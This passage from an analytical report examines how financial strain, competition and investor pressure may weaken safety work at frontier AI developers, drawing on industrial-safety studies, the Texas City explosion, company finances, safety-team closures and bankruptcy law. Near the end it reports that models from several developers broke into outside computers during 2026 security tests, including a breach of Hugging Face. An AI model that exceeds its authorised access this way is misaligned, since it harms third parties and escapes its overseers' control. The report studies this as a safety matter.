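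*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews this literature to ask whether insurance could make frontier AI developers safer. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.) He reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental damage. He also describes an effect, identified by the economist Randolph Beard, that makes precaution cheaper for a poor company. If an accident bankrupts the company, the money it had spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so those precautions cost the owners nothing. This discount shrinks as accidents become less likely. In the example above, it lowers the cost only from $3 million to $2.985 million, so it offers little protection against catastrophes.

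Owners also stand to lose expected future profits, which gives them a reason to keep the company in business. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who distinguish bankruptcy after an accident from bankruptcy caused by low profits. If accidents are the main threat to the company's survival, its owners may take more care than is best for society. But if low profits are the main threat, each dollar spent on safety makes failure more likely, and care can fall below the level that the judgment-proof problem alone would produce.

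A developer that fears losing its customers to a rival is probably in the second position. Trout describes an "existential race to capture market share" in frontier AI, which he expects to skew research spending away from safety. Falling behind is a near and fairly likely danger, while a ruinous lawsuit over a catastrophe is remote. Competitive pressure and financial strain worsen each other when a company with little cash depends on one product for its future.

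This is still mostly theory. Evans and Gilpatric built their model with pollution in mind and assumed that a company's profits cluster around one likely value. They accept that the profits of a company launching a major new product may be closer to all or nothing, in which case the company's level of care can rise and fall irregularly with its assets. Their model also leaves out managers who care about safety for reasons other than money.

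### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw have done the most careful study of whether companies' finances affect workplace safety across many industries. They matched injury records from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics with the financial accounts of the companies that owned each workplace. Their main sample has 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009.

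Cohn and Wardlaw studied debt and injuries by comparing workplaces with themselves over time, using those that appeared in the data at least twice and allowing for trends in each industry and state. Comparing indebted companies with debt-free ones would mislead, because heavy machinery both injures people and makes good collateral for loans. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's debt (about 22 percentage points of its assets) was followed the next year by 5.6% more injuries, relative to the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. These increases are larger than the reduction that earlier studies estimated for a safety inspection with a fine.

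The timing suggests that debt comes before injuries. Injuries rose with debt levels from one and two years earlier but had no relation to later debt. If accidents were draining companies' cash, injuries would have been related to later debt too. However, companies with more cash had fewer injuries only when Cohn and Wardlaw compared different workplaces, not when they compared each workplace with itself over time. They caution against reading the debt result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

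They then looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 credit became scarce, which hurt companies whose debts happened to be falling due. During the 2000s, swings in the oil price gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

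| Event | Workplaces affected | Implied change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Owned by companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | In one of two models, the result lost statistical significance when the comparison stayed within industries |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Owned by companies with much debt falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | The two groups differed in industry and in earlier injury trends |
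| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, from 19 companies |

Each result has an obvious flaw, and the percentages depend on rough estimates of how much cash each event moved. The case for a causal effect is still reasonably good, because the three events affected largely different companies, and without a causal effect the same pattern would have to have appeared in all three by coincidence.

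*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety deteriorated after companies violated loan covenants, and attributed this to pressure from creditors to cut costs. Covenants are promises in a loan contract, such as keeping debt below some multiple of earnings, and breaking one gives lenders the right to intervene. Earlier research had mostly emphasised the benefits of creditors monitoring managers, and both effects could be real.

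### Airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examines whether 35 large American airlines had fewer accidents in the year after a higher operating margin, using data from 1957 to 1986. It controls for factors such as flight length and whether the airline flew in Alaska. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

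In the basic model, the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The effect seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. For the largest ones, profits had no clear relation to accidents.

Rose got more striking results from incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident and are far more common than accidents. Between 1981 and 1986, small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin. Among the largest airlines, however, the more profitable ones reported more incidents. Airlines have some discretion over what they report, so these figures may partly reflect how candid they are. If struggling airlines report less, as Rose thought they might, the true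 effect for small airlines would be larger than she estimated.

Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose attributed this to small samples, and her own result also became inconclusive when she split her data into shorter periods. Even all 35 airlines together had too few accidents to show which aspect of a company's finances mattered most.

Service quality is easier to measure than safety because airlines lose luggage every day. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) examined mishandled bags and late arrivals, controlling statistically for the possibility that poor service causes financial trouble. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress. Bankruptcy had a different effect, which is a reason not to treat all financial trouble as one condition. Lost luggage provides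 little direct evidence about crashes, but the results show that distress affects day-to-day operations.

### Results that point the other way

The most important contrary evidence comes from American metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines how safety changed with world metal prices, which a single mine can't control. When prices rose, mines became richer, but injuries and safety violations increased substantially. A later version (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a boom relaxes the financial limits on safety spending but also makes every hour spent on safety more expensive, because the mine could have used that hour to dig valuable ore.

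Injuries fell when a price change gave a mine's owner more cash without making that mine's own output more valuable, which supports the idea that a lack of money harms safety. But the study also shows that a rush to produce can harm safety more, as it did in these mines.

Airline data from a later period also complicate the link between financial strain and accidents. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Peter Madsen on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen doubted that managers consciously trade safety for a financial target. A company close to its target may have the most to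 gain from a small saving, while one far below it may have stopped trying to reach it that year. Caskey and Ozel (2017) similarly found more injuries at firms that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' forecasts.

Higher debt does not always come with worse safety. Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a firm can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule that inspectors check. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw later found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though such purchases usually involve a lot of borrowing. They suggested that the new owners had freed managers from short-term pressure to please the stock market.

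Taken together, the studies make it more likely than not that a shortage of cash worsens safety, other things being equal. They do not support the stronger claim that poor companies are dangerous and rich ones are safe. The quarterly targets managers are under pressure to meet seem to matter at least as much as how much money the company has.

The effects are also much smaller than the tenfold increase assumed for the fictional developer. If strain came in one year out of five and raised each safeguard's failure rate by 12%, about the largest figure in Cohn and Wardlaw's experiments, three safeguards would be less than 1% more likely to fail together than if they failed independently. Rose's estimates for small airlines imply 38% to 90% more reported incidents after a one-standard-deviation fall in margin. Even a 90% increase in failure rates would make a triple failure only about 1.3 times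 as likely as if the safeguards failed independently.

These comparisons are crude. Injury rates do not measure how often safeguards fail, and a one-standard-deviation change in debt is common, and most companies survive it easily. Severe distress could have much worse effects. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a study of airlines by Georges Dionne and colleagues in which debt seemed to affect accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets. None of these researchers measured several safeguards at one company at the same time, which would be necessary to detect a common cause. The best available evidence of a common cause comes from investigations of individual disasters.

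### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. They overfilled a distillation tower. Its level gauge gave a false reading, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid poured over the top of the tower, through the emergency relief valves and out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary office trailers close to the vent.

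The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in its final report in March 2007 that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure to produce had weakened safety at the refinery. BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% after it merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, and it asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. One control-room operator was running three units, and the operators were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Maintenance staff had left faulty instruments in service. Managers had passed up several chances to replace the old vent with a flare.

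Cohn and Wardlaw cite the explosion as a case in which cost pressure led to a decision not to replace a worn valve. The fuller account is more useful for studying compound risk. The alarm, training, staffing and vent were separate safeguards, and any one might have prevented some or all of the deaths, but they all depended on money from the same refinery and parent company.

The refinery's record also looked reassuring, as Rasmussen's model would predict. Liquid had risen too high in the tower during most of its start-ups over the previous five years without causing a disaster. BP's managers watched the rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts. That rate was low, and the Board found that it had misled them about the danger of explosions. This is also a reason for caution about Cohn and Wardlaw's results, since a company could keep its injury rate down while the risk of a catastrophe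 grew.

It is harder to say how much the budget cuts were to blame. Investigators had documents showing the cuts, the smaller training department and the warnings that managers received before the explosion, including a consultants' survey a few weeks earlier in which workers said they feared a serious accident. But no investigator could show that the tower would have stayed within its limits under the old budget. Some of the equipment was decades old, and Amoco had also put off replacing it. On the day of the explosion, the crew departed from the written procedure, as earlier crews had done.

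A second inquiry, led by former secretary of state James Baker, reviewed all five of BP's American refineries and was more cautious about motives. Its January 2007 report found that BP had not always provided the resources that safety required, but the panel did not find enough evidence to conclude that the company had deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. The panel also found serious weaknesses in how all five refineries managed the risk of fires and explosions. Four of them had not suffered a disaster like the one at Texas City, so such weaknesses can persist for years without causing one. Someone who studied only Texas City would overestimate how reliably cuts lead to catastrophe.

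BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world in 2004 and could have afforded the repairs. The pressure came from cost targets that its executives set. Texas City is therefore good evidence that a single financial decision can weaken several safeguards at once, but it reveals little about companies that are running out of money.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI developers

The benefits of safety work at an AI developer are invisible, like those of maintenance at a refinery. If testers find a dangerous flaw before release, the release is delayed and no incident occurs. If they find nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model is safe or the test was poor. Limited liability also matters here, because the catastrophes that developers assess, such as a pandemic with millions of deaths, would cost more than even the richest company owns.

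In some ways, AI developers have weaker incentives for safety than companies in the industries economists have studied. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, partly, they think, because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Airline passengers can choose another carrier, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack might have had no dealings with the developer. Trout argues that markets do much less to discipline companies over accidents that harm outsiders, and that liability therefore has to provide more of the discipline. If so, AI developers face less pressure to protect safety budgets when money gets tight, and financial strain could have a larger effect on them than it had on factories or airlines.

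Airlines must also meet detailed, binding outside standards, such as how often to inspect an engine. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may have watched the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less room to cut safety when profits fell. That would explain why she found no clear effect on their accidents. AI developers face few such outside requirements, and they choose many of their own safeguards through safety frameworks that they can rewrite.

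Researchers also can't repeat these studies on AI developers soon. Rose had 726 yearly records from an industry that must report its accidents, and could barely detect an effect. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, their serious incidents are few and varied, and they have much more discretion over what they disclose. Researchers could more easily measure what precedes an accident, such as testing hours per model or vacancies on a security team, if companies published those figures.

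The mining results may be the most relevant. A developer that can't meet customer demand faces the same choice as a mine when metal prices are high. Each engineer or computer chip assigned to testing could have been earning money, even if the developer has plenty of cash.

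## Money and safety work at AI developers

The leading AI developers were not short of cash in late 2026. Their sales were growing fast, but they had promised to spend far more on computing over the coming years than they were earning. They could therefore come under financial strain, though nobody has shown that they already have.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the most financially exposed because they have no older business to fund their AI work. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue.

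### Revenue, cash and computing contracts

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus a company files with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Outside auditors must check the yearly accounts in an S-1, but usually not the figures for part of a year. Anthropic reported revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, according to the summary in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026, revenue reached $16.3 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the company took in about $3.45 billion more cash in those six months than it spent on operations and equipment.

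The S-1 also includes a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it came from notes and similar instruments that investors can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable because Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

OpenAI's financial figures are less reliable. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company filed for a share offering in June 2026. Because the filing is confidential, outsiders depend on what OpenAI tells investors and what people tell journalists. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion.

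The 2026 figures for Anthropic in the table below come from the company's filings, as reported by Tully, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's revenue and loss also come from PYMNTS, and the rest comes from a December 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

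| | Anthropic | Basis | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Company filing | $10 billion | Press reports of an investor presentation |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | Company filing | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source |
| Cash and similar reserves | $122 billion before its share sale | Company filing | Over $130 billion at the end of September | Company statement |
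| Computing and related commitments | $900.9 billion | Company filing | About $750 billion by 2030 | Press report |

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments vary with what people count. Tully adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic has to pay 70%, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the computing. A *New York Times* tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) is up to $807 billion over a decade, but includes deals that depend on conditions such as how much capacity a supplier delivers. The $900.9 billion figure comes from a later filing and covers leases and purchase commitments of all kinds. It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

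A contract that a company can't cancel works much like a loan, since the payments stay the same when sales fall. Anthropic's sales could fall quickly because most customers pay for what they use and a few of them supply much of the revenue. Financial Express notes that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic still looks able to meet its near-term commitments comfortably. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts its proceeds at about $104.8 billion after fees, including a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. That brings its reserves to roughly $227 billion. Only $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months of 30 September, so the company could pay that amount three times over even with no sales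 revenue.

OpenAI has less financial slack. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company will burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, its $130 billion in reserves would last a little over three years. But the 2027 projection assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue were 20% lower and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $61 billion, and at that rate its reserves would last about two years.

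A shortfall of that size is plausible. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). (Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it exceeds what a growing company has actually earned.) The *Journal*'s unnamed sources say the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the internal outlook. OpenAI had also reduced its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it first wanted. Its spokesman responded that the company was in the "very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business was growing rapidly.

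The developers' finances also depend on one another. SpaceX reported AI revenue of $7.6 billion for the third quarter. Most of it came from renting computing to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. SpaceX also put $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending into AI. If Anthropic's customers cut back, SpaceX, which owns xAI, could lose income too. A fall in the stock market would affect all the developers at once. The Paypers reports that after the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4% on 5 November, investors lowered what they would pay for Anthropic from about $1.4 trillion or more to as little as $1.1 trillion. Even Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

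None of these companies is short of cash yet. Financial strain is more likely to come from investor demands, especially at OpenAI, which is behind its targets and wants to list its shares in 2027.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which relays the report, says that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its share offering, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company had also recently closed its video app Sora, and its head of safety and its ethics lead had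 left.

OpenAI denies the *Financial Times* report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, but the newspaper has not withdrawn the story. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat received the same answer (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

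Both sides accept that senior people in separate groups now look after separate dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. Engadget reported staff cuts, but Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. If that is right, the company may be doing as much testing as before.

The new arrangement matters more for compound risk than for any single danger. Constantin's article argued that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain does. Whether that is enough depends on how much time and staff she has for questions that no one group covers, such as what happens if a cyber incident occupies the people who would be testing a biological safeguard. Specialists in separate groups might also do better work on their own subjects, which is a good reason to organise a company that way.

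A shortage of cash was almost certainly not the cause, since OpenAI could afford a preparedness team. ETV Bharat reports that the company had just completed a share buyback worth nearly $7 billion, and that its annualised revenue had grown from $24 billion to about $40 billion since the end of 2025. If the *Financial Times* is right about the streamlining, the pressure came from OpenAI's wish to look lean and focused to future shareholders. That would count as mild financial strain related to investors. Competition with Anthropic and a strategic decision to concentrate on ChatGPT explain the same facts about equally well, and the three motives probably overlapped.

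### Earlier team closures at OpenAI and xAI

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team never received anything close to the 20%. OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups to integrate the work better, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had more to do.

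OpenAI was attracting billions of dollars at the time but could not buy chips as fast as it wanted. Safety research therefore competed with products for the same chips even though the company was not short of money, much as safety competed with digging in the busy metal mines. Separately, Sutskever had voted with the board to remove Altman in November 2023, and their working relationship may not have recovered.

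The promise also did little to protect the team's share of computing. OpenAI did not regularly publish how much computing the team received, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had broken the promise or was just slow to start fulfilling it. Nobody outside the company had the right to enforce it.

People explained xAI's approach to safety as a matter of belief. *The Verge* reported in February 2026 that former employees said the company's safety team was effectively gone, and that one said Musk regarded safety measures as a kind of censorship. Musk's defence was that safety is everybody's job at his companies and that a separate department would mainly reassure outsiders.

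His argument has some merit. Safety engineers in other industries also worry about departments that write reports nobody reads, and Rasmussen's work suggests that a small team can do little against pressures on everyone else. But if safety is everyone's job, nobody may take responsibility for a problem that falls between two groups.

xAI was losing money when the team shrank, or at least shortly before. The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* gives a loss of $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2025. It had also raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026, so it could have paid for a safety team. The AI unit made a profit of $431 million in the third quarter of 2026. If money had been the obstacle, xAI should now be rebuilding the team, and if it doesn't, Musk's own explanation becomes more convincing.

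### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer required this in all cases. *Semafor* reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

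Parallax's *the trust* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, says the new rule has two conditions: Anthropic must be ahead in the race, and the risk of catastrophe must be material. The post lists three reasons the company gave: it was often unclear whether a model had reached a threshold, which muddled the public case for safety; the political climate had turned against regulation; and the stricter requirements at higher capability levels needed the whole industry to act together.

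None of these is a shortage of money, and Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier the same month. Competition is the obvious cause, since the rule explicitly takes it into account. The rule has some logic, because if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous models still arrive and the careful company has less influence over them. But the rule makes a pause least likely when the leading companies are level, which is also when they have most reason to hurry. If every developer adopted it, none would have to stop in a close race.

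According to the same blog post, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also argues that the old promise put pressure on teams to play down what their models could do, because a high result might have forced the company to stop. If that is accurate, the promise was weakening the testing it depended on. A strict rule about one safeguard can damage another, and a company that adds such rules should expect some of this. Dropping the promise was not necessarily the best remedy, since using an outside evaluator would have been another way to protect the measurements.

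Anthropic's position had changed little by October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. By then Anthropic also had hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that those contracts, together with quarterly forecasts to shareholders, create a powerful incentive against any pause.

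That is plausible, but it depends on what the company pauses. If it stops training a new model, it can still sell the existing ones. Anthropic was struggling to meet demand in 2026, so during a short pause it could have used some of the idle training chips to serve customers, and the pause might have cost it little. A pause would be much more expensive in a year of weak demand, because the company would still have bills to pay while the chips went unused.

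### Staff numbers, testing time and spending on safety

A regular count of the people and hours devoted to safety work would be better evidence than the closures and broken promises that attract attention, but only a few isolated figures are public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, when they had previously had months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

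Both figures have problems. Kokotajlo had left the company and was counting from memory, using his own definition of safety work. The number of days spent testing is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers did, since an automated suite can run in an afternoon what took a team weeks in 2023. A test for financial strain would need consistent figures for several teams at one company over several years, along with the company's cash position. Each case above concerns one team or one promise, so even if money had caused all of them, they would not show that it had weakened several safeguards together.

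There is also good evidence that AI developers sometimes put safety ahead of commercial interests. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, though a company preparing to sell shares would normally prefer to advertise its speed. OpenAI interrupted training and shelved a planned release after the incidents of summer 2026. Mowshowitz criticises much of Anthropic's prospectus but thinks it understates how much the company is willing to pay for safety.

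Anthropic's ownership may also help. According to Asianet Newsable, a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters and has no financial stake through those shares. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to make the company cut its testing budget. However, Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and many employees own shares whose price they presumably care about.

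Those decisions make it hard to argue that developers always put revenue first, but the companies made them when business was good. Anthropic had just had its first profitable quarter, and OpenAI's sales surged in September. Like the fictional developer's normal years, a good record in 2026 is fairly weak evidence of how either company would behave with a year's cash left. OpenAI missed its targets in the fourth quarter, so there may be a better test if it again has to choose between delaying a model and meeting its forecast.

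### If a developer runs out of money

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to insolvency, but the scenario is still worth examining because insolvency would put more safeguards under pressure at once than any budget cut would.

A company in financial trouble would start losing staff before a court was involved. Valuable shares give employees a strong reason to stay, but that reason disappears when the shares collapse. Security engineers and safety researchers can find other jobs quickly, and the company would lose them just as rivals and foreign governments realised that its weights were poorly guarded. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a struggling developer, and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection carried on as a much smaller company that still owned its models, but within days it had lost the people who understood them.

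American law offers two main forms of bankruptcy. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the managers usually keep running the company under a court's supervision while they negotiate with creditors or look for a buyer. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over and sells the company's assets. In both cases the model weights are part of the company's property, and the managers or trustee control them until any sale. Their main duty is to get creditors as much as possible. The court can approve a sale that frees the buyer from most earlier claims on the property. Competition authorities could object to a sale to a large rival, and the federal government could block a sale to a foreign buyer.

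A sale also transfers only the copies of a model's weights that people know about. Weights are files, and several cloud companies may have copies on their servers.

Monitoring for misuse would continue only if somebody paid for it. A company in Chapter 11 typically borrows to stay open, and the lender approves a budget, which would have to cover monitoring as well as wages and electricity. The study of loan covenants mentioned earlier found that workplace safety got worse once creditors could intervene, which is a reason to worry that monitoring would be cut. The safest course might be to switch the service off, because nobody can misuse a model they can't reach, and spend the remaining money on guarding the weights. But creditors would want the service running because it brings in money and makes the company easier to sell.

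The law has some protection against dangerous neglect. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon property in breach of state laws that protect the public from identified hazards. The property in that case included toxic waste oil. A judge might extend the principle to an unmonitored AI model, but a state would first need a law that identifies the hazard, which is harder to recognise in a model than in a leaking tank.

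If an AI developer went bankrupt, what happened to its promises would depend on their legal form. A bankrupt company can choose which continuing contracts to keep. If it drops one, the other party can claim damages but may recover only part of them, so even Anthropic's "non-cancellable" computing contracts would not be fully protected. Suppliers generally can't cut off service over old bills without the court's permission, but they can require payment for new use. Customer contracts would probably pass to the buyer along with their rules against misuse.

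A buyer has no obligation to adopt the old company's safety framework or the voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Anthropic's Trust would also lose much of its power, because its right to choose directors comes with shares in the old company. It would have no say over a buyer that had acquired only the weights. A company that merely bought a frontier model and ran it might also argue that California's law on frontier AI doesn't cover it, because the law defines a developer as someone who has trained such a model or begun to.

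The bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe suggests that a company's pledges can survive bankruptcy when a law gives somebody the job of defending them in court. 23andMe filed in March 2025, holding genetic data on around 15 million people. Bankruptcy law has a special rule for selling personal data when a company has promised not to, and the court appointed an ombudsman to protect customers' privacy. Several states also fought the sale. The eventual buyer, a nonprofit led by one of the founders, agreed to keep the company's privacy promises. No similar rule covers a promise to monitor an AI model.

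A forced sale outside bankruptcy looks more likely, and it might turn out fairly well. Amazon and Google own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, sell it computing and resell Claude to their own customers. Either could keep a security team paid from the first day. But both also compete with Anthropic, and if a buyer merged two safety teams to save money, it would repeat on a larger scale what the *Financial Times* says OpenAI did.

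### Public ownership as a last resort

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a different buyer, the US government. Writing in *The Guardian*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that people who feared what corporations would do with AI started both companies, but that market incentives came to drive these companies too. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), they think the companies would be valuable to society even if the business failed. They think it might fail because each expensive model earns money for only a few months before a newer one replaces it, and free Chinese models are not far behind.

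A government that owned the developer would not need to sell the model weights to repay creditors, and it could keep monitoring going through a bad financial year. But public funding also lapses, as it does for American agencies when Congress fails to pass a budget, and a government might want to use a model for surveillance or war. Nationalisation could also take months of legislation and court cases, while staff would be leaving in the first few weeks.

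Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects to public ownership in general, and in particular to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. It argues that dominant technology companies tend to lose their position without government intervention, as it says Facebook did. This answers the worry about lasting monopoly but is less reassuring about bankruptcy, where the danger comes from a company losing its position.

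Altman has said that nationalisation doesn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory" (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). Smaller steps are more probable. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). The federal government already owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and holds what President Trump called a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it unusual power over that company's operations. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a sale of the weights without running the company. The share would not pay anyone to watch the model in the meantime, so the government would still need to set money aside before the company ran out of funds.

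## How failures at AI developers combine: the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. All three companies were well funded, and none blamed a shortage of money. The incidents are still the best public evidence of how failures at AI developers combine, because OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what went wrong and in what order.

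The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote the classic work on accidents of this kind, *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't easily see. He called it tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, which leaves little time to stop or improvise. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine, however careful its staff are. He also argued that extra safety devices can make this worse by adding parts that interact. Critics reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both properties and good safety records. The theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. But it suggests asking,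 about any incident, whether anyone could have foreseen how the failures would connect and how long people had to stop them from combining.

### From a test at OpenAI to a break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's part comes from OpenAI itself, in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the models' behaviour. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

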